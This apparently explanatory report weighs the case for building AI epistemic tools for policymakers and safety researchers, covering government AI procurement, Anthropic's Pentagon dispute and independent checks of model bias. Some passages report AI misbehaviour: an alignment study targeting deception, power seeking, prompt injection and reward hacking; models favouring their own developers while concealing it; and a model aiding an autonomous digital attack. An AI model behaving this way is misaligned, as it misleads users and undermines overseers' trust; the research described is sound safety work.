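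Much of this dispute is about the length of the counterfactual window, so someone who thinks a tool will appear by default should be willing to say when. If it would appear three months after the project delivers, the objection is strong unless a crucial decision falls in those months. If it would appear three years after, the objection is weak. The date is likely to be later for tools that make forecasts with little commercial value, such as whether a treaty on AI would hold.

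### Whether the work speeds up AI in general

Better epistemic tools could also make AI more capable at other things, including dangerous ones. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt weigh this risk against the benefits. They think some applications, such as automated negotiation, are so peripheral to AI progress that they could affect its speed only by creating hype, which attracts investment, or by drawing talented people away from other AI work, which slows it. For applications that would speed up AI research itself, they compare the benefit of having the tool earlier with the preparation time the world loses.

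80,000 Hours expects any contribution to hype to be tiny compared with the billions that companies already spend. It is more concerned about particular skills. A system that forecasts well may also plan well, and planning ability is part of what could make advanced AI dangerous. For this reason, 80,000 Hours considers fact-checking tools much safer to build.

A commenter on Forethought's 2026 article raised a harder version of the problem. Much of research consists of working out what is known and what follows from it, so a general improvement in AI's epistemics may improve its other capabilities just as much. The commenter doubted that the two must rise equally, but nobody in the exchange offered a measurement. *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop* argues that one such improvement, teaching models to notice and correct their own errors, might on balance help with alignment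 (making AI systems act as people intend), even though it would also raise capabilities.

A commenter on *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion* noted that AI does best where training data is plentiful, as in games and coding, and lags in areas such as philosophy. If good reasoning in such areas requires AI to learn from as little data as people do, success would bring a large jump in general ability. The author replied that two other routes are to collect data and feedback on good reasoning about fuzzy questions and to build extensive scaffolds around existing models. A footnote to the post suggests that systems made of many cooperating agents are less likely to improve the models directly.

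The usual advice about avoiding redundancy can conflict with the aim of not advancing general capabilities. A dataset of careful reasoning outlasts any one model because developers can train the next one on it, but that training could also raise general capabilities. A scaffold for checking claims about city budgets does little outside its own task, but the next model may not need it. A team worried about both problems can keep its data for testing instead of training, or choose narrow tasks such as fact-checking.

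### Whether the people could do more elsewhere

The example's $840,000 doesn't account for what else the team could have done with its time. After subtracting the $400,000 cost, the project added $440,000. If the same people could have added $500,000 on another project, they should have chosen that one, even though the assistant worked and was worth more than it cost. If the project frees a rival team to build something else useful, that counts in the project's favour, but the benefit is small if the rival moves to an arbitrary product.

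Estimates of how many people should do this work differ widely. Forethought suggested in 2025 that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) should focus on speeding up useful AI applications, including epistemic tools. It expected that the right share could later exceed half. It argued that the area was underexplored and that people could work on many projects in parallel instead of competing for influence over a few policies. The reader who objected that such applications would be built by default put the share nearer 5%.

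80,000 Hours would like to see a few hundred more people working in its narrower area of decision-making tools, but rates the area "sometimes recommended", below its top priorities. It gives as reasons that there are few established jobs, that good projects are hard to pick, and that some projects might achieve little or do harm. It also acknowledges that it may be underrating the area.

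## Serving small groups with high-stakes decisions

The case for serving a small group with high-stakes decisions has three premises. The first is that better decisions by a few people can do a great deal of good; otherwise the tool matters little. The second is that the group is too small to attract a large company, which would be a much richer rival. The third is that the group's needs differ from those of ordinary users, since a general model will serve ordinary needs well enough.

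### How much a few decisions can matter

Coefficient Giving calls a decision high-stakes if it substantially affects many people. It had in mind decisions by lawmakers, senior officials, scientists, and executives at AI and biotechnology companies. In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden thought that most of the risk of an AI takeover came from "unforced errors" by people who did not want one. He estimated that a takeover would be less than half as likely if people had reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the danger. This is one person's judgement, but it explains why a tool with a few hundred users could be worth building.

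Some tools need only a few users. *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, a forum post, gives the examples of automated searches of public sources for journalists and aids to reflection for a handful of key decision-makers. Tools that trace claims to their origins, by contrast, depend on wide public trust for much of their benefit. The post deliberately presents the favourable case, but acknowledges that better forecasts for an influential elite could also do harm. Finnveden thought it might be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful tools at about the same time, so that they could check one another. A team that serves a governing party's advisers therefore has a reason to offer the tool to the opposition too.

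A small group makes few decisions, so a tool has to improve each one by more to cover its cost. The hypothetical assistant for city governments informed 420 decisions, so it covered its cost if it improved each by about $950. If a group makes only 20 decisions a year, a tool with the same cost and window informs 14 of them and has to improve each by about $29,000 on average. That much improvement is easy to reach on a national budget but hard to reach on most committee business.

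So far there is little evidence that AI has improved such decisions. Decker's *Who Uses AI in Congress?* found that AI had spread widely in the US Congress without changing the bills that members propose. Members who used it were no more productive than those who didn't, after accounting for their earlier productivity. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports that a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant with 1,000 staff at the UK's Department for Business and Trade saved most users time, but the department found no evidence that this raised productivity. Both findings concern general assistants. A specialist tool might do better, but its makers would have to show that it does.

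### Whether the group is too small for a large company

A large company does not need to build a special product for policymakers if it can sell them its existing one. The Washington Post interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers for an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried as *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). Both chambers of Congress have cleared Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and the House has also cleared Claude. Staff use them to sort constituents' letters, draft amendments and prepare questions for hearings. In South Dakota, where legislators have no full-time staff, state senator Amber Hulse uses AI to research policy and write speeches and legislation.

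In preliminary figures from the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), 88% of parliaments report using AI. In *Governing Before Rules* (2026), Bárcena Juárez and Cardona-Gómez surveyed 42 legislative advisers in Mexico City and described how AI enters their work before parliaments adopt formal rules.

The British government retired its Redbox tool in 2025 because products such as Copilot and Gemini had become widely available in government. The Incubator for AI, a team inside government, had built Redbox to give civil servants secure access to language models, and rolled it out to over 6,000 users. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reports that the responsible department also closed Parlex, a tool for searching and analysing decades of parliamentary debates. Ian Murray, the minister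 for digital government, wrote that more modern platforms had superseded several of the closed pilots. Another reason for the closures was that he wanted their teams for other work. The department kept Consult, which analyses responses to public consultations, and Extract, which digitises old planning documents.

National legislators and officials are therefore a large enough market for a general assistant. A narrower job within their work, such as checking one department's submissions to ministers, may still be too small. Frontier developers' contracts and prices, which a later section covers, affect how long such jobs stay too small.

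### What policymakers need from a tool

Policymakers have to defend their claims in public, so they need to know where each one came from. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) points out that officials who use an AI summary in a ministerial submission put their own names to it. Congressional staff told the Post that chatbots occasionally invent bills, and one aide pasted a chatbot's reply, timestamp included, into the public summary of an amendment to the annual defence bill. Providing real references will not set a specialist tool apart for long, but the tool can also link each statement to a page in the department's own files.

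Political neutrality is harder to define. The House's version of Copilot refuses to criticise parties or politicians, which prevents one kind of bias. But a model could still give different policy advice to two aides who word the same question differently. Coefficient Giving wanted tests of whether small changes to a prompt push the answers towards a political ideology. A committee's non-partisan staff need a tool that passes such tests, but a member's press office may want a partisan one, so the two groups need different products. One Democratic staffer's office has explored giving AI the lawmaker's past statements so that it can write in his voice.

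Redbox had an early advantage because staff could use it with confidential material. The Department for Business and Trade wrote in its public record of the tool that staff previously had no language model they could use with material marked official-sensitive. That advantage shrank once government bought secure versions of general products. Specialists have more room where confidentiality rules are stricter. The Inter-Parliamentary Union reports that France's National Assembly lets cloud-based AI process only public information and requires secure on-premises systems for confidential data. A small team could supply such a system, perhaps with an open-weight model.

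Data rules may not stop people from using general models. House guidance forbids staff to put constituents' information into a chatbot, but most staff interviewed did not know the rules, and none could name a case of formal punishment. One Republican aide had loaded years of contacts and text messages into a personal Claude account. A tool that mainly offers safe data handling may therefore appeal more to managers than to its intended users.

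Policymakers also need answers before they decide. In Lamond, Illescue and Pawelek's *Transforming Rapid Evidence Assessments with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), staff at the Department for Business and Trade describe how slow reviews of existing research delayed policy work. Reviewers had to search large databases, shortlist papers, extract the useful information and arrange the findings. Specialist AI tools can speed up all of this, but so can general models. A specialist tool has a better chance of remaining useful if it is already built into a fixed step of the process, so that officials would use it without having to remember that it exists.

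The same department has tried this. When the Incubator for AI retired Redbox, the department kept its own version, which it had developed for two years, and renamed it DBT Assist. Users choose a tool for a particular job instead of starting with a blank chat window. One tool checks submissions to ministers for clarity and evidence, and another extracts information about companies from internal databases. A policy adviser called the checker "an independent pair of eyes". This comment is encouraging, but it does not show that the checker does better than a general model given the same submission and a good checklist.

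### Forecasts and friction in government

There is less evidence about how officials use forecasts, and most of it is the opinion of people who support forecasting. Finnveden acknowledged that judgemental forecasting, which relies more on people's judgement than on statistical models, had not taken off among professionals. He guessed that its methods helped, but not enough for outsiders using them to beat experienced professionals, and that professions change slowly. He expected AI forecasting to spread more easily because people already measure AI with numbers, and because its advantage over human experts would eventually be large.

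Accuracy may not be enough to persuade officials, however. Coefficient Giving observed that a record of accurate forecasts often fails to convince decision-makers, so it sought tools that also show the reasoning behind a forecast and help people choose between actions. Few officials will know what to do differently if a candidate's chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%. A conditional forecast, such as one of emissions under a particular carbon tax, is more useful to them. A startup that wins the Metaculus Cup has shown that it forecasts well, but a ministry still may not use its forecasts.

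Finnveden preferred to improve tools outside government first and offer them to officials later, because he expected working with governments to involve more friction. He called this a weakly held guess, and would have welcomed an attempt by someone who knew governments better. The Department for Business and Trade's experience suggests that insiders face less friction. It got Redbox running in one month in 2024 with help that outsiders rarely get, namely joint workshops, a staff secondment and code that the Incubator for AI shared.

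But approval does not guarantee use. Congress adopted chatbots quickly, yet staff use only about half of the 6,000 Copilot licences the House bought in 2025. A team that stays outside, though, may build something officials don't need because it never watches them work. Finnveden wanted tools for AI companies to develop in close contact with their users. A team could get some of the benefits of both approaches by testing early versions with former officials on public documents while it seeks permission to work with current ones.

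### Safety researchers inside and outside AI companies

AI safety researchers are also a small group whose work could matter a great deal. Those at frontier developers have colleagues who can build tools for them, often with models not yet available outside the company. Those at universities, charities and government institutes depend on what they can buy, download or build themselves.

Anthropic has supported work on research tools that could serve its own staff. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could find ways to train unwanted behaviour out of other models. They did the work in Anthropic's Fellows Program and studied ten failures:

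- sycophancy, or giving way to a user's stated belief;
- complying with jailbreaks, which disguise harmful requests;
- prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in data;
- power seeking;
- deception;
- hallucination, which here meant making claims that a given source does not support;
- social bias;
- privacy violations;
- reward hacking, or exploiting a stand-in for the real goal;
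- concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round an agent proposed a method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks by the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

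share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

If a model's score rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the method has closed 0.3/0.4, or 75%, of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

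The experimenters then asked 28 human researchers for ideas. They had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass it. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

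The comparison favoured the agents because they could test and revise their methods, while the humans could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflated it. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the comparison as direct. A chart in Anthropic's summary shows the agents closing 85% of the gap on deception and the humans 20%, but the human figure is the average of six researchers' proposals. The agents' best method was 20% better than the best human one. The later version of the paper has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which fits the evidence better because the agents need benchmarks to aim at.

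The last experiment is more discouraging for a startup that wants to sell research tools to a developer's safety staff. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. An outside team would need access to the unfinished model to try this.

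Outside researchers can get some of these tools for free. Anthropic has published the code for the automated researchers. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) released another open-source agent, which trains models to reduce failures such as sycophancy and political bias. Chen and colleagues have already used Petri, an open-source tool that tests models in simulated conversations, to check their methods. Published code isn't evidence that many outside groups run it, so anyone planning a rival tool should ask them whether they do.

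Cost is unlikely to stop them. Chen and colleagues put the model fees for one agent at about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the literature survey and computing time for training. A specialist tool that does the same job has little to offer. Specialist tools have more to offer on failures that are too rare or too new to have benchmarks, or that appear only when an agent works for days. Chen and colleagues suggest, for instance, a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. Outside researchers may also want a check that is independent of the company whose models they study.

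### How to check a proposed user group

Before building anything, a team can find out whether a particular group meets the three premises. The check takes five steps:

1. Count the decisions a year that the tool could inform, leaving out routine ones.
2. Ask members of the group to describe the last five, with the dates of the drafts, meetings and deadlines. Past decisions are better evidence of need than polite interest in a new tool.
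3. Find out what they consulted each time, including colleagues, outside experts and unapproved chatbots. Some people will admit to the chatbots only in private.
4. Run the plain-model baseline on the five cases, using the documents and news available at the time. Ask members to compare its answers with what they actually used, without telling them which is which.
5. Find out who can approve the tool, what information they would let it hold, and how long approval takes.

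Several people may share the power to approve a tool. In theory, a House office must have its own AI policy before it can use Copilot. Davies (2026), in *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament*, asks whether discussions of AI are confined to digital staff or also include libraries and data experts. A team that has persuaded only the digital office may still need to meet with several other groups.

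Suppose a committee makes 20 suitable decisions a year. For three of its last five, the plain model does as well as the briefing members used. For the fourth, the model lacks confidential figures, and for the fifth, members needed a warning weeks earlier, before anyone had thought to ask a question. If these five decisions are typical, the tool could help with eight a year, or 5.6 over a window of 8.4 months. To cover its $400,000 cost, it would have to improve each of those decisions by about $71,000 on average.

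Two out of five cases is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 5% to 85%, so the cases are more useful for finding out what is missing than for estimating the share. One gap, the lack of confidential figures, disappears as soon as someone authorizes a general model to read them. The other, early warning, requires a system that follows the committee's agenda without waiting for a question, which gives the team something more lasting to build.

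## Frontier developers' move into government work since 2025

The US Defense Department began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). That same year, Finnveden and Todd suggested that small teams build tools for officials. Frontier developers made a larger move into government work in 2025. In June, Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies, and OpenAI brought its public-sector work together as OpenAI for Government. In July, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It was one of several awards the Pentagon made to frontier developers around that time.

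### From one dollar to half price

From August 2025 the offers reached the whole federal government. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for other agencies, made agreements with the companies under the OneGov programme. OpenAI charged each agency $1 for ChatGPT. Anthropic charged $1 for Claude and offered it to all three branches of government. Google charged each agency $0.47 for a year of Gemini.

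All three offers were due to end on 30 September 2026, and this is what followed:

| Model | First price | Extension | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | none | 50% off token charges until 31 December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 | to 31 October 2026 | 40% off token charges |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency for a year | to 15 November 2026, then again | none yet |

Agencies now pay for ChatGPT and Claude by use, based on the number of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) that the models read and write. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reports that OpenAI requires no minimum spending and waives its fee of $15 per user a month. For an agency with 1,000 users, that fee would come to $180,000 a year before any charges for use. Anthropic's new terms also have no minimum, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude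 Agreement* (2026). Google first extended its deal by about six weeks, as FedScoop's *Google extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* reports, and Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, reported the second extension in November.

The ChatGPT and Claude deals also cover state, local and tribal governments. OpenAI said more than a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT, and its deal would expand access to about 23 million people. The hypothetical assistant for city governments would now compete with half-price ChatGPT in any American city.

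Suppose a department checks 20,000 submissions to ministers a year, and each check uses tokens that cost $0.20 at list price. At half price, the department pays $2,000 a year. An outside team that needs $200,000 a year to maintain its own specialist checker would have to charge $10 per check, 100 times as much. Each of its checks would then have to be worth $9.90 more than ChatGPT's, on average. That is a small amount for a submission about a large budget, so the price gap alone need not rule out the specialist tool. But the team would have to prove the difference to a buyer who already has a tool that works.

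By GSA's own count, OneGov has saved more than $1.8 billion, about $1.6 billion of it from AI, but the true saving depends on what agencies would have bought at full price. Small firms have been slower to benefit. In October 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) reported the first direct contract with a small firm, about fourteen months after the first AI offers.

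### GenAI.mil

While GSA bought cheap access, the Pentagon opened a single portal, GenAI.mil, to its whole workforce of more than 3 million military members, civilian employees and contractors in December 2025. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. Within about two months, five of the six military services had made it their main AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* (2026).

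GenAI.mil's user numbers come from officials who want it to succeed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department had 80,000 AI users in December and 1.5 million by June (DefenseScoop, 2026). The War Department, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, had announced a million unique users in February in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. Kelley (2026) reported almost 1.7 million users in early July in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. By late September, an official claimed more than 2 million users in one week, according to Defense One's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026).

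A count of unique users includes people who opened the portal once. Michael said that a million and a half people were using AI every day. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts by 22 May. That is about 44 prompts per user in less than six months, which makes daily use by most of them unlikely.

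OpenAI took nearly seven months to get ChatGPT onto the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal after the partnership was announced. The Pentagon announced it on 9 February (MeriTalk, 2026), and in June an OpenAI manager still expected to launch in July (Edwards, 2026). ChatGPT arrived on 31 August, together with xAI's Grok. A small team should expect its approval to take at least as long.

Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the models are cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest authorisation for sensitive but unclassified data. In March OpenAI also announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks. Redbox's early advantage came from its permission to handle confidential documents, which frontier developers can now offer too.

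### Tools that governments had built

GAMECHANGER was the Pentagon's specialist AI-supported search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, and its owners claimed that it often cut research from months to hours. In June 2026 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026) announced that it would shut the application on 26 June and move the search to GenAI.mil, starting with Gemini. Users would get a trial version that day and the full version later in the summer.

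CDAO gave two reasons for replacing GAMECHANGER with Gemini, the growing use of GenAI.mil and the department's plan to become "AI-first". The British government had retired Redbox on similar grounds. CDAO's announcement includes no test of whether Gemini finds the right policy more often than GAMECHANGER did. A specialist tool can be retired for such reasons even if it is still more accurate than its replacement. GAMECHANGER's documents are still in use because Gemini relies on them to answer the same questions.

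Another government-built tool, the Army's recruiter chatbot Staff Sgt. Star, was still in use in November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Recruiters ask it which waiver an applicant needs and how to process the waiver, and it answers from approved Army procedures. The Army also uses it to separate questions about procedure from software faults, so fewer needless requests reach the help desk. A general model with no access to those procedures couldn't do this reliably. But the Army built the chatbot in less than three months, and someone with the same documents could probably rebuild it inside GenAI.mil just as quickly.

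Officials are already building narrow tools on GenAI.mil. CDAO reported that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents there in its first six months. Ryan Hetrick, an Army captain, leads a team that works alongside military units to build tools on GenAI.mil and other Pentagon platforms. He said that one agent his team built at Fort Campbell cut a cybersecurity task from 100 hours to 15. The figures are his own, but they suggest that officers can build their own tools for jobs too small for Google, a source of competition that the advice from 2024 left out.

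### What the companies supply to officials

The products now cover most of what a general policy assistant would do. GenAI.mil offers chat, analysis of uploaded files, search of the user's own documents and the web, and a deep research mode. ChatGPT Mil, the military version of ChatGPT, adds projects and custom GPTs, which are copies of ChatGPT that a user sets up for one job. Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, a critical commentary, mentions that ChatGPT Mil also has search with detailed citations. ExecutiveGov lists market research for purchasing staff among the uses of Grok for Government. Pentagon officials have boasted of using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

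In October 2026 Google moved closer to what the specialists offer. FedScoop's *Google launches Gemini for government services as new 'agentic solution'* describes a product, still in preview, with ready-made skills for government staff, including interpreting policy, checking compliance with regulations and supporting purchasing. The product can also include agents made by other companies, so a small team could become a supplier on Google's terms.

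None of these feature lists includes scored forecasts. An official can ask ChatGPT how likely a ceasefire is to hold, but that doesn't build a track record. Savage Minds quotes contract language under which AI companies provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", but that passage concerns the risks of upcoming AI models and has little to do with forecasts for policymakers in general.

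Outside checks on the models' answers are missing too. FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services, and the Pentagon's impact levels cover how a service protects data. Neither measures how often the model is wrong about a regulation, or whether its policy advice leans towards one party. In August 2026 OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 models to agencies through a FedRAMP-authorised product. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) notes that this was only weeks after one of the company's advanced models had helped to carry out an autonomous digital attack.

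### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Claude was also meant to join GenAI.mil. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. Talks failed, and on 27 February and 3 March 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. This summary comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

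The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began to remove Claude from its systems. It also required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the results differed.

In California, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, calling the government's record "slim". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that she found the designation invalid under the first law and unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion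 Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the first law requires the government to show a bad motive, whereas the appeals court held that the second requires only a reasonable concern about risk. The judges accepted evidence that Claude had refused some researchers' questions and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation.

The case is still open. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that had favoured the executive.

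People disagree about whether this was politics. Seventeen former national security officials, who had served under both parties, told the court that the Pentagon announced its conclusion first and found reasons afterwards. They warned of a licence "to punish any company that falls out of favor" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of essential AI creates real uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. This has some force, since a commander can't plan around a tool that may refuse. But OpenAI got its agreement for classified networks in March while keeping three "red lines" of its own, so limits on use did not by themselves disqualify a supplier. Without the full text of both contracts, it is hard to say how much the limits differed.

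Whichever explanation is right, a small supplier that sells to government should be able to replace the model under its tool within days. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that contractors that built products on Claude now face legal risk and disruption, although they had no part in the dispute. A supplier should also ask what would happen if its own findings embarrassed a minister, since most makers of epistemic tools, unlike Anthropic, could not afford two lawsuits.

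Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok filled the portal without Claude, so the dispute did not open a gap for small teams. It also did not shut Anthropic out of government entirely. FedScoop's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* reports that GSA extended the $1 offer in September. GSA then announced the new discount on 27 October, eight months after Trump told every agency to stop using Claude.

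### What is left of the case for serving officials

The premise that officials are too small a market for a large company has proved wrong, at least in the United States. Finnveden made his suggestion in January 2024. By August 2025 an agency could get ChatGPT for a dollar, and GenAI.mil opened that December. A team that starts building a general assistant for US officials now would not get them one any sooner, because they already have an equivalent.

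Narrow document tools lasted somewhat longer. GAMECHANGER closed about six and a half months after GenAI.mil opened, despite the advantage of belonging to the department that closed it. This is only one case, but a team planning such a tool could use six months from the arrival of a general platform as its pessimistic estimate. A tool may last much longer where rules on confidential data keep general products out, as in France's National Assembly. Holding the only well-organised copy of an agency's rules also helps, though the agency usually owns the rules and can give them to Google.

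The premise that officials have special needs has held up better for forecasting and for checks on the models. The rush of products has made those checks more necessary. If two million people in one department use the same three companies' models, an error that those models share can reach many memos before anyone notices. The OneGov discounts lower the price of the models but do not fund the search for such errors, so a team that wants to do this work will need other funding.

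## What independence from model developers means and when it matters

Suppose a ministry has moved its staff to ChatGPT and wants to know how often the answers misstate a regulation. It could ask OpenAI, ask ChatGPT, or pay someone else to find out. The argument for paying someone else has three premises:

1. Some users need to know whether a developer's model is accurate, honest or safe.
2. The developer has an interest in the answer.
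3. A more capable model does not remove that interest.

If all three are true, users will still need an outside checker after general models improve. A forecasting scaffold has no such protection.

### Testing the premises

There is good evidence that users need to know how often chatbots make errors. The company Forum AI asked four leading chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. When Forum AI also counted bias and poor choice of sources, which depend more on the assessor's judgement, 90% of the election answers failed. Someone who asks a single question can't estimate the error rate, because that takes many answers.

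A developer wants its model to look good. This often encourages accuracy, because customers notice an invented court case. But it works against users when they cannot check an answer and the company benefits from a particular one. To detect such bias, Finnveden suggested in a 2024 essay for Forethought that evaluators ask pairs of questions that are alike except that one touches the developer's commercial interests, and compare how evasive the answers are and which sources they use.

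*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind. In one, a user considering an investment in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such difference, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. A model could reasonably take the question to be about the named company's prospects, so the team also tried a question in which the company appeared only as a tag on a tweet. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still leaned towards Anthropic. On the bubble question, Claude's reasoning often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate. Many of the biases were small. The team developed its tests mainly on Claude, which probably makes Claude look worse than its rivals.

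*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) looked for the same tendency in how models discuss bad news. It collected 206 negative stories about seven AI companies and used 25 prompts to ask 21 of those companies' models about them. Other models graded how favourable each answer was. The paper then estimated how much more favourably each company's models treated their own maker than other companies, after allowing for how the other companies' models treated the same stories. A score of 0 means no favouritism and 1 is the maximum. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Alibaba's, Meta's and Google's were close to zero.

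Google and Meta have the same interest in good publicity as xAI, so that interest does not always produce a biased model. But users could not have worked out from a few conversations which companies' models were biased, since Finke and Casper needed thousands of graded answers to find out.

The premise about capability is the easiest to dispute. For all four companies whose models showed a bias, the newest model that Finke and Casper tested was the least biased. This may be a trend, a coincidence, or a result of newer models being better at recognising tests, since Claude said it suspected a test in at least 23 answers. Even if the bias is shrinking, the company still gains from good publicity, so users still need someone without that interest to tell them whether the bias has gone. Ordinary training may not remove it. Betley and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning, which rewards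 a model for good answers, may struggle because no single answer reveals the bias.

Better models reduce part of the need for independent checks. If ChatGPT's errors about regulations fell from one answer in ten to one in a thousand, the ministry would have less reason to pay for regular checks. The need for independence also doesn't make any particular checker hard to replace. Finke and Casper published their code, so anyone with a modest budget can repeat their study on next year's models.

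### Five kinds of independence

An organisation can be independent of a developer in one way and dependent in another. A reader can check each kind separately:

| Kind | Test |
|---|---|
| Ownership | Find out who can replace the director, sell the organisation or close it. Does any of them own, or work for, a company that it checks? |
| Funding | Subtract all the money that comes from the companies it checks and from their main investors. Could it still pay its staff for a year? |
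| Access | List what a developer could take away, such as accounts, unreleased models or internal records. Which past findings could the checker have produced without them? |
| The checker's own model | Replace each AI model in the process with another company's and repeat a sample of verdicts. How many change? |
| Freedom to publish | Ask who sees a report before release and whether they can change, delay or block it. Has the checker ever published something that embarrassed a funder? |

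The Washington Post's comparison of chatbots' political leanings shows why one test of independence is not enough. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, the Post disclosed a content partnership with OpenAI but still reported that the model behind ChatGPT answered nearly every question with only left-leaning arguments, while Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. The Post therefore passes the test of publishing something awkward about a partner. Whether it passes the funding test depends on how much of its income comes from OpenAI.

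Finke and Casper's study also has a weakness: it used Google's Gemini to score whether news stories were relevant and damaging enough to include, and then found no problem with Google's models. This may not have distorted the result, because the analysis accounts for some stories being worse than others, and human experts suggested 17 more stories. It would still be worth repeating the study with another company's model choosing the stories.

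### When the checker runs on the model it checks

Many checkers use a general model to grade answers, because people are too slow and expensive to grade thousands of them. If the company being checked made that model, the model may favour the company's answers.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured this in medicine. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family, answered 620 questions that doctors had asked while treating patients. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the names hidden. The measure of self-preference is:

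self-preference = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the self-preference is +2. Both ranks are for the same answer, since a model may rank its own answers first simply because they are the best. Claude Opus 5 ranked its answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also ranked them highest, so its self-preference was only 0.97.

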